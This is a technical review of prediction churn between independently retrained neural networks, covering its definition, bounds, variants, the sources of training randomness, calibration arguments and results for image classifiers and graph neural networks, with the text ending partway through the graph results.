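# Prediction churn between retrained neural networks: what it measures and why matching predictions can hide different learned features

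## How prediction churn is defined and measured

Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same settings usually produces two models with nearly the same accuracy that assign different classes to some inputs. Prediction churn, or disagreement, is the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five copies of one image network, ResNet-v2-50, were trained independently and all reached an accuracy of around 76%, but their predictions on particular photographs varied widely. Even copies that predicted the right class could give it very different probabilities.

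Accuracy hides churn because it is an average, so a retrained model that gets one more input right and another wrong keeps the same score. Those individual changes matter when a decision depends on a single prediction. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) points out that a patient's estimated risk, and therefore the recommended treatment, can depend on the random seed of a training run. Churn also bears on whether two copies of a network that agree on an input have learned to recognise the same things in it. It was not designed to answer that question, so judging how much it can show takes some care.

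### Classifiers and the randomness of training

A classifier takes an input and returns a number for each possible class. In most neural networks, the last step is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, meaning positive numbers that add up to one. A photograph might get 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here fox. The prediction records only that class, so fox at 0.6 and fox at 0.99 count as the same prediction. In a two-class task, the prediction changes if the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

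Training starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and changes them in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. A seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, determines the starting weights, the order of the batches, and the random alterations that many training recipes apply to images. Retraining in the strict sense changes only the seed and keeps the data, architecture and recipe the same.

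Hardware is harder to control because graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many operations in parallel, and the order in which these finish can change how the results are rounded. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues held everything else constant, runs on CPUs ended with identical weights, but runs on GPUs diverged within 100 steps. Large networks can fit the training data about equally well with many different sets of weights, so a tiny early difference can lead a run to a different set.

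### Networks that classify the nodes of a graph

In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) extended the study of churn to graphs, which consist of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In Cora, a standard test case, the 2,708 nodes are documents and the 5,429 edges are citations between them. Each document comes with a record of the words it contains. The task is to sort the documents into seven classes using only 20 labelled training documents per class.

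A graph neural network classifies a document from its own words and those of nearby documents in the graph. Each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for every node by combining the node's current vector with those of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's vector includes information from nodes up to two edges away. The last layer outputs the class scores.

Designs differ in how much weight they give each neighbour. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), in which the shape of the graph fixes these weights before training. If $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, plus one for the node itself, then the vector of neighbour $j$ enters the sum for node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. For example, if a document has three neighbours and one of these has eight neighbours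 of its own, that neighbour gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 9} = 1/6$ in every training run. Training adjusts the matrix in each layer that transforms the vectors.

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed weights on neighbours with learned ones. Its graph attention network (GAT) computes a score for each pair of node and neighbour from their vectors, then applies a softmax to the scores around each node so that the weights add up to one. Because the parameters that produce the scores are learned, a second training run can weight the same neighbours differently.

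Klabunde and Lemmerich illustrate churn with a small constructed graph in which two runs classify equally many nodes correctly but predict different classes for a third of the nodes. The definition of churn allows this, though they measured much less churn on real graphs.

### The definition and its bounds

Let $\hat y_1(x)$ and $\hat y_2(x)$ be the classes that two models predict for input $x$. Over $N$ test inputs,

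$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_1(x_i) \neq \hat y_2(x_i)\right],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two classes differ and for 0 if they match. With more than two runs, the usual practice is to average over all pairs. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so one can compute churn on unlabelled data.

The labels still limit what churn can be, through the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the two models:

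$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{churn} \;\le\; \min(1,\; e_1 + e_2).$$

The upper bound holds because two different answers cannot both be right. Every input on which the models differ is therefore an error by at least one of them, so the number of such inputs cannot exceed the two models' combined errors. The lower bound holds because, if the second model makes more errors than the first, at least as many errors as the difference must fall on inputs that the first model classifies correctly, and the two predictions differ on those inputs.

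If models A and B each classify eight of ten test inputs correctly, both are 80% accurate, but the churn between them can be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

| Overlap of errors | A is wrong on | B is wrong on | Classes differ on | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors, same wrong classes | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | none | 0% |
| One error in common, same wrong class | 9, 10 | 8, 10 | 8, 9 | 20% |
| No error in common | 9, 10 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 40% |

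A churn of 20% can also occur when both models misclassify exactly the same inputs. If the task has three or more classes, both may get inputs 9 and 10 wrong but predict different wrong classes, so two of their ten predictions differ.

The accuracy of two models therefore doesn't determine their churn. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) also notes that two runs can disagree on any fraction of inputs from zero to twice their error rate, but reports that in practice deep networks disagree about as often as they err, as in the middle row of the table. This pattern is empirical and doesn't follow from the definition of churn.

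### Variants for a pair of models

Because errors limit churn, it helps to measure churn separately among correct and incorrect predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues do this, as do Klabunde and Lemmerich, who call the two rates true and false disagreement. In the middle row of the table, model B changes one of A's eight correct predictions (12.5%) and one of A's two wrong ones (50%). In the bottom row, the figures are 25% and 100%. The rate among wrong predictions can reach 100% at any accuracy above 50%, but the maximum rate among correct ones falls as the models become more accurate. For two models with 80% accuracy, that maximum is 25%, because B makes only two errors and so can change at most two of A's eight correct predictions.

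Normalised churn corrects for accuracy more directly. Klabunde and Lemmerich subtract the lowest possible churn and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

$$\text{normalised churn} = \frac{\text{churn} - |e_1 - e_2|}{\min(1, e_1 + e_2) - |e_1 - e_2|}.$$

The corrected values for the table's three rows are 0, 0.5 and 1. The correction can change a comparison substantially. A churn of 5% is half the maximum possible between two models with 95% accuracy, but only an eighth of the maximum between two models with 80% accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), also lists a simpler version that divides churn by the error rate of one of the models.

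All of these work on the top class alone, and a sceptic may suspect that churn is mostly a matter of near ties. Bhojanapalli and colleagues took up that suspicion with surrogate churn, which compares the full output probabilities $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$:

$$\text{surrogate churn}_\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x \left\| \left(\frac{f_1(x)}{\max f_1(x)}\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\frac{f_2(x)}{\max f_2(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \right\|_1 .$$

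The formula divides each probability by the largest one, so that the top class gets the value 1, and raises the results to the power $\alpha$. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two models over all classes, halves the sum and averages over the inputs.

With two classes and $\alpha = 1$, model outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) count as a full disagreement under ordinary churn but give a surrogate churn of only 0.04. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.89. Surrogate churn also captures differences that ordinary churn misses. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) predict the same class but give a surrogate churn of 0.28. As $\alpha$ grows, every value below 1 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the top class, and the formula becomes ordinary churn. Surrogate churn was also substantial on the image data sets that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried, so near ties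 alone do not explain the disagreement.

### Many runs: flip rates, the Rashomon set and ambiguity

Many training runs make it possible to measure how unstable the prediction for a single input is. Miller and Blume retrain a model 100 times and turn each estimated risk into a yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold. A patient's empirical decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of runs that give different decisions for that patient. If 90 runs lead to treatment and 10 do not, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and the flip rate is about 18%. The flip rate averaged over all patients equals the churn averaged over all pairs of runs, because both averages count the same disagreements. For the risk estimates themselves, they record the width of the range that covers the middle 95% of runs.

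A different tradition starts from the set of acceptable models. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error (or loss, the quantity that training minimises) lies within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon \right\}.$$

Nobody can list every model in this set for neural networks, so researchers work with an empirical Rashomon set, which consists of the models they have trained that fall within the margin. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that this empirical set contains only good models that the chosen training procedures can reach, so there may be others that no run would find.

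The usual summary of a Rashomon set is its ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two of its models differ. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write it for a set $\mathcal{R}$ as

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{f, f' \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f'(x_i)\right].$$

The formula for ambiguity is similar to the one for churn, but for each input it takes the maximum disagreement over all pairs of models instead of using a single pair or an average. If one model among fifty predicts differently from the rest, the input counts in full. Adding a model can create a conflict on an input but never remove one, so ambiguity either rises or stays the same as the set grows.

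The measured rate of disagreement depends on how many runs are compared. Suppose that every run predicts the same class on 90% of test inputs, and that on each of the other 10%, each run independently predicts one class with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. On an input from that 10%, two runs disagree with probability $2 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.18$, while $M$ runs fail to be unanimous with probability $1 - 0.9^M - 0.1^M$.

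| Number of runs | Expected average pairwise churn | Expected ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 9.9% |

Every row uses the same training recipe. Comparing the ambiguity from 50 runs with the pairwise churn from another study would suggest a false fivefold difference.

In this example, ambiguity levels off at 10% once the runs have exposed all the unstable inputs. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an early levelling-off on employment data. Small sets of models also gave values close to those from a collection of roughly two million, provided the small sets varied both the data and the parameters.

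Ambiguity can also be much higher than the largest churn between any two models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines linear classifiers whose error is within one percentage point of a baseline model's. On one data set, at least one competitor reversed the baseline's prediction for 44% of people, but no single competitor did so for more than 17%, because different competitors reversed the predictions of different people.

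### From disagreement to churn

The measure is older than its present name. In 2004, Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, defined disagreement for two-class tasks as the rate at which two independently trained models classify unlabelled inputs differently. They hoped to estimate a learner's error without labels, and their algebra shows why that works only in part. If a share $e_x$ of training runs gets input $x$ wrong, two independent runs disagree on it with probability

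$$d_x = 2 e_x (1 - e_x).$$

Disagreement between runs is highest on inputs that half the runs get wrong. An input that every run gets wrong adds no disagreement, although it counts in full towards the error. A learner that assigns the same class to every input also has no disagreement, however high its error. Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the average error and little else. For example, a disagreement rate of 18% implies an average error of at least 10%, but the matching upper bound of 90% is too loose to be useful.

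Twelve years later, *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, named the quantity churn and studied it in a commercial setting, where a company replaces a classifier with an improved version and wants as few unnecessary changes as possible. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, when the new model corrects some errors and changes nothing else. It can also be as high as 19%, when the new model corrects all the old errors and makes new ones on 9% of the inputs. The accuracy gain is the same in both cases, but confirming it takes far more labels when churn is high. At 1% churn, every changed prediction is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough for statistical significance. At 19% churn, only 10 in 19 changes are improvements, and the company has to label almost 1,000 of them.

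Cormier and colleagues study churn from a product update. In one of their experiments, the first model is trained on 4,000 examples with 84 input variables and its successor on 5,000 examples with 89, so some of the churn is what the developers wanted. Madani and colleagues define disagreement over independent draws of the training data, and in their experiments they train one model on each half of the labelled examples. Neither paper compares models trained on the same data with different seeds. Bhojanapalli and colleagues hold the data fixed and study how much churn the randomness of training causes by itself.

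Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, define cross-sample churn as the probability that two models trained on independent samples from the same population predict different classes for the same input. A laboratory normally has only one data set, so they approximate independent samples with bootstraps, each made by drawing $N$ times with replacement from the data set's $N$ examples. Each bootstrap contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and two bootstraps share about 40%. Every training seed gets its own bootstrap, so the measured churn presumably includes some effect of the seed as well.

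*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) treats predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and industrial churn as names for the same phenomenon. This is reasonable when discussing the general concern that equally good models disagree, but risky when interpreting churn rates, because a rate means little unless we know whether the seed, the sample or the whole product changed between the two models. The kinds of instability do overlap in the inputs they affect. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the inputs on which models in an empirical Rashomon set conflict often include most of those whose predicted class changes after a data update.

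### What churn leaves out

Churn compares two models' top classes on a particular set of test inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that models that always agree on easy inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. More importantly, churn gives no information about how either model arrives at a class. Models with different outputs must differ internally, but models with matching outputs may differ internally too.

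Models that make the same predictions may use different input features. For example, one network may classify a photograph as a cow because of the animal's outline, and another because of the meadow behind it. The models may also differ in their representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces in the hidden layers between input and output. Finally, they may differ in procedure, the sequence of steps that leads from input to answer. Two people adding the same long numbers can differ in this way, if one starts from the right and carries while the other adds the hundreds first and corrects afterwards.

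Each of these differences can occur without the others. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, reorders the list of activities in that layer without changing the features in use or the procedure. The two people who add in different ways read the same digits, so a test of which digits affect the answer could not reveal the difference between their methods.

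## Image classifiers retrained from scratch

Bhojanapalli and colleagues published an early measurement of the churn that training randomness alone causes. They trained a network design ten times on each of five collections of labelled images, with new starting weights, a new data order and new random crops and flips in every run. The collections included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers seen from the street) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). They used LeNet5, a small and old design, for SVHN, and residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, for the others.

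| Data set | Accuracy | Churn | Churn among correct predictions | Churn among wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, or 11 of the 10,000 test images, but two runs still predicted different classes for about 570 images. Based on the last two columns of the table, the first run classified about 246 of these correctly and the second got them wrong. Since the runs are about equally accurate, roughly as many must have gone from wrong to right. That leaves about 80 images that both runs got wrong but assigned to different classes.

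ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier can be wrong in many more ways. Between the two runs, about 450 of every 10,000 predictions changed from right to wrong, 450 from wrong to right, and 630 from one wrong class to another. About four in ten of the changed predictions were therefore wrong in both runs.

The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks have similar accuracy, yet churn is 15.2% on one and 26.8% on the other.

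### Fixing one source of randomness at a time

To find out where churn comes from, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller, 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, five times in each setting. Accuracy was about 91.7% throughout. When everything varied between runs, churn on CPUs was 8.0%. They then gave all the runs the same starting weights, the same sequence of images, or both. To fix the image sequence, they stored the order of the images and their random alterations in advance, so every run saw the same data at every step.

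| Held fixed between runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Sequence of images | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

Fixing the starting weights alone removed more than a quarter of the churn, while fixing the sequence of images alone removed almost none. But once the starting weights were fixed, fixing the sequence as well reduced churn from 5.7% to zero on a CPU. The total can't be divided into separate shares for each source, because a single source that is free to vary can produce most of the churn.

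The remaining 3.7% on GPUs comes from rounding. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the result of rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

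Bhojanapalli and colleagues overstated the problem when they called this source of churn unavoidable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, switched off the operations in cuDNN, a widely used GPU library, whose results vary between runs, and lost about 15% in speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful control of seeds and settings can now make training repeatable on a given platform and software release. Exact repetition is generally not guaranteed between CPUs and GPUs, between GPU generations or between software versions.

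Training can be repeatable without being stable, though. The 0% on CPUs means the five runs were copies of a single run. A different seed would still have changed the predicted class of about 8% of the images, and repeating the first run would not show which ones.

### A change of one bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen ran a similar test with more runs. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 90.0% accuracy, 100 times for each source of randomness, keeping all other sources fixed. Churn was 10.7% when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only cuDNN's rounding varied. When all sources varied together, churn was 10.7%.

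To understand why such different sources have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed the last binary digit that the computer stores for it, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, keeping everything else identical. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 percentage points, after two epochs by 2.3, and after three by 10.4. The accuracies then converged, and both networks finished at about 90%. However, networks that differed at the start by one such bit still disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, practically as many as networks with entirely different starting weights.

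The result held for several other image networks and a small language model. For an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the one-bit change gave 20.6% churn and all sources together gave 20.7%. But on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, the one-bit change produced only about half of the full churn, 0.30% against 0.56%.

The one-bit change did not alter any test predictions for linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. Training such a classifier reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. Training a network with hidden layers can lead to many different solutions, and Summers and Dinneen found the instability with just one hidden layer.

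In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) repeated the experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the predictions of the changed network and its otherwise identical counterpart differed on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. The change had less effect in short training runs, apparently because its effect takes time to grow to full size. In those runs, churn was 7.0% to 7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds.

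### When in training the runs separate

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show in *The Butterfly Effect* when training is most sensitive to such changes. They train a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, copy it, and slightly perturb the weights of one copy. Both copies then continue training on the same images in the same order, with no rounding differences, so any difference between them at the end must come from the perturbation.

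They measure the separation mainly by the loss barrier. To compute it, they blend the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions and check how far the blend's training loss rises above that of the two networks. Blends of networks in the same valley of low loss work about as well as the originals, so a high barrier means that the networks ended in different valleys.

At the start of training, perturbing a single weight was enough to cause a high barrier. After about 125 of 25,000 steps (0.5% of training), the same perturbations had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large perturbations, a tenth of the size of the original random weights, produced a barrier. Jordan found that churn also tended to be higher when the perturbation came earlier in training, meaning that the two networks' predictions differed more.

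Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons behave identically but can still have a barrier between them. To test whether this explained the barriers, Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink. The matching method may have missed a better arrangement, but they consider this unlikely because the method does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights.

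Summers and Dinneen had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about timing. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the seeds differ, and accuracy still varied nearly as much between runs as when the seeds differed from the start. But a new seed after epoch 50 changes every batch of images for the remaining 450 epochs, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturb the network only once. A network can be robust to one small disturbance and still diverge after thousands of them.

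The timing may also help explain why two tests of the sources of churn disagree. Rounding alone produced nearly the full churn in Summers and Dinneen's experiments but less than half of it in those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Bhojanapalli and colleagues warmed up the learning rate (the size of the training steps) over the first 15 epochs and used batches of 1,024 images, while Summers and Dinneen used a 3-epoch warm-up and batches of 512. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warm-up and larger batches both make training less sensitive, so these differences should reduce the churn from rounding, although nobody seems to have tested whether they are large enough to explain the gap. Short training cannot easily explain it, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 450 epochs.

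All these networks started from random weights. Many current image classifiers instead start from a network pre-trained on a large collection of images, which developers then fine-tune on their own task. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. The networks they tested included vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with up to 632 million parameters. The advantage varied with the task, and for some language models longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable. These results are hard to translate into churn, because two networks without a barrier between them can still classify individual images differently. Published churn rates for current designs seem to be scarce, so the rates from 2021 are not reliable estimates for today's image classifiers.

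### The gap between the two most probable classes

Two runs that separate in training need not disagree on a given image. Whether they do depends on how far their probabilities move and how clear the original prediction was. Bhojanapalli and colleagues made this precise. Let $\gamma_1(x)$ be the gap between the highest and the second-highest probability that model 1 gives for input $x$, and $\gamma_2(x)$ the same for model 2. Then

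$$\text{churn} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}_x\Big[\, \|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\|_1 > \min\{\gamma_1(x), \gamma_2(x)\} \Big],$$

where $\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities over all classes.

To prove the lemma, suppose model 1 predicts fox and model 2 predicts dog. In model 1, fox leads dog by at least $\gamma_1$, so the probabilities of these two classes must shift by at least $\gamma_1$ in total for the prediction to change. For example, model 1 may give fox 0.6, dog 0.3 and cat 0.1, and model 2 may give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Here the distance equals the sum of the two gaps. It can't be smaller than that sum when the predictions differ, because the shift has to cancel fox's lead and then create dog's. The condition in the lemma is therefore looser than it needs to be.

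The lemma gives only an upper limit. On ImageNet, surrogate churn with $\alpha = 1$ was 35.0%, more than twice the ordinary churn, so probabilities often changed while the top class stayed the same.

It also suggests reducing churn by widening the gaps or by bringing the models' probabilities closer together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried widening the gaps alone by adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions, but churn on ImageNet fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%. This makes sense because when two models favour different classes, making both more confident also moves their probabilities further apart. Co-distillation, which trains two networks together to match each other's outputs, reduced churn to 11.5%.

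### The case that variance between runs is harmless

Jordan argues that differences between runs matter much less than they seem to. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. That gap might tempt a developer to train many times and keep the best network.

To test whether some networks were really better than others, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. Better networks should do well on both halves, but the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points.

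Errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, about 22.0% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8% did. A run's accuracy therefore behaves like the result of many separate coin tosses, each with its own odds. One run may classify a few more of 10,000 images correctly than another by chance, but on a much larger set of images their accuracies would be nearly the same.

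Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images, which is to subtract the variance that the independent tosses would produce from the variance of accuracy on the test set. This correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.149 percentage points to 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and, over 1,000 runs, from 0.118 to 0.034 on ImageNet. Jordan calls the variance harmless in this sense, because every run yields a network of almost the same quality.

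### Calibration and the case that churn is unavoidable

Jordan also argues that this variance is inevitable. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), on which this argument builds, reported that networks disagree about as often as they err and traced that pattern to calibration. A set of runs is calibrated if the share of runs that predict a class equals the probability that the class is correct. For example, among the images that 70% of runs classify as cats, 70% should be cats.

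Take an image from a task with two classes, cat and dog, on which 70% of runs predict cat and 30% predict dog. Two independent runs disagree if the first predicts cat and the second dog, or the other way round:

$$0.7 \cdot 0.3 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.42.$$

Now consider the expected error. If the runs are calibrated, an image with this split is a cat with probability 0.7, in which case 30% of runs are wrong. It is a dog with probability 0.3, and then 70% of runs are wrong. The expected error is

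$$0.7 \cdot 0.3 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.42.$$

The two sums are the same because, under calibration, the true label has the same distribution as the prediction of one more run. Comparing a run with the label is then statistically like comparing it with another run. With more classes, let $q_c$ be the share of runs that predict class $c$ for an image. Averaged over all images,

$$\text{expected churn} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c q_c (1 - q_c)\Big] = \text{expected error}.$$

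The equality holds on average over many images with the same split, but not for each image separately. Two runs disagree on the image in the example with probability 0.42 whatever its true label, while the error rate on it is 0.3 if it is a cat and 0.7 if it is a dog.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. The table compares error with churn in the experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues and two by Summers and Dinneen.

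| Data set and network | Error | Churn | Churn as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.0% | 10.7% | 107% |
| SVHN, LeNet5 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 111% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 24.0% | 15.2% | 63% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (Summers and Dinneen) | 28.1% | 20.7% | 74% |
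| iNaturalist, ResNet-v2-50 | 39.0% | 27.0% | 69% |

Churn nearly equals error on both CIFAR collections and is fairly close to it on SVHN. The two still matched when Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small; both were 8.4%. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, churn is only about two thirds of the error.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the difference between expected churn and expected error cannot exceed a measure of calibration error summed over all classes. For the larger ImageNet network, the difference is 8.8 percentage points, so the calibration error must be at least that large. Churn is lower than error because the ImageNet runs share mistakes, evidently more than perfect calibration would allow.

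Part of the reason may be that all runs learn from the same images. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and those that differed only in their starting weights had 33.7% error and 30.7% churn. When the networks also had separate training data, churn rose to 34.8% at almost the same error. But this effect is much smaller than the gap on ImageNet. Photographs with doubtful labels could add to the gap, since all runs may agree on a reasonable class that the label contradicts. Jiang and colleagues' networks also fitted their training data almost perfectly, which ImageNet networks typically don't. None of these studies tests which explanation is right.

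Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise a practical objection to using churn as a substitute for the error rate. They found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

Jordan derives from calibration how much accuracy must vary between runs. For a task with two classes and $n$ test images, the variance of test accuracy is the error rate divided by $2n$, provided all runs would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The formula fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. For more classes, Jordan proves a lower limit on the variance.

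The mathematics is sound, but churn is "unavoidable" only for training procedures that are calibrated across runs, and calibration is not guaranteed. The CPU runs with everything fixed had an error of about 8% and no churn. Averaging the outputs of several networks provides a more useful counterexample. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Summers and Dinneen, single networks had 10.0% error and 10.7% churn, averaged pairs had about 8.2% and 6.9%, and averaged groups of four had about 7.3% and 4.6%. Churn fell faster than error, so a developer who can run several networks can get churn below the error rate.

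### Stable averages and individual predictions

Whether the variance is harmless depends on what the classifier is used for. If only overall accuracy matters, Jordan's evidence is convincing, and there is little point in searching for a lucky seed. But the same experiment includes the image that only 36.2% of the networks classified correctly, so the seed determines whether a network gets that image right. Stable average accuracy doesn't help someone who depends on that prediction.

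The same problem arises when a prediction guides a patient's treatment. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, across several medical data sets and network designs, sets of more accurate models make fewer conflicting predictions. Better accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Calibration across runs doesn't help the patient much either, because a hospital that uses one trained network sees only that network's prediction, not what the other runs would have predicted.

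Seeds can also produce differences that do not average out. One example is certified robustness, the number of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small alteration can change the prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across 10 seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. For comparison, it cites a study of ImageNet accuracy that found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% across 50 seeds. Seeds that did well on one set of test data often did well on a second, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on two data sets, so the networks evidently differed in a real property that their accuracy would not have revealed.

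Jordan found another exception in images unlike those in the training data. The 1,000 ImageNet networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects, their true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 percentage points, and its variance was 58 times that on the photographs. Networks that did better on the sketches also tended to do better on a second collection that contains many drawings, although the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.14$). Independent coin tosses would not produce this pattern, which suggests that some runs relied a little more than others on features that photographs and drawings share.

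## Which nodes and other inputs get unstable predictions

Graphs make it easier to study which inputs churn affects, because one can measure each node's position. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained 50 GCNs and 50 GATs on each of seven graphs and compared all pairs of runs. The 50 runs differed only in their starting weights and in GPU rounding. The networks had two layers, and every training step used all the labelled nodes, so there was no batch order to vary.

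CiteSeer and Pubmed are graphs of scientific papers and their citations. In CS and Physics, edges join researchers who have written papers together. In Computers and Photo, they join products that Amazon customers often buy together, and in WikiCS they are links between Wikipedia articles on computer science.

| Graph | GCN accuracy | GCN churn | GCN churn among wrong predictions | GAT accuracy | GAT churn | GAT churn among wrong predictions |
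|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 69.1% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 69.0% | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Pubmed | 76.8% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 75.7% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| WikiCS | 79.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 79.6% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Computers | 81.0% | 10.5% | 33.3% | 80.9% | 9.0% | 27.9% |
| Photo | 90.8% | 3.8% | 24.7% | 90.4% | 3.9% | 23.7% |
| CS | 90.8% | 3.3% | 20.0% | 90.7% | 3.6% | 22.0% |
| Physics | 92.7% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 91.9% | 3.8% | 25.9% |

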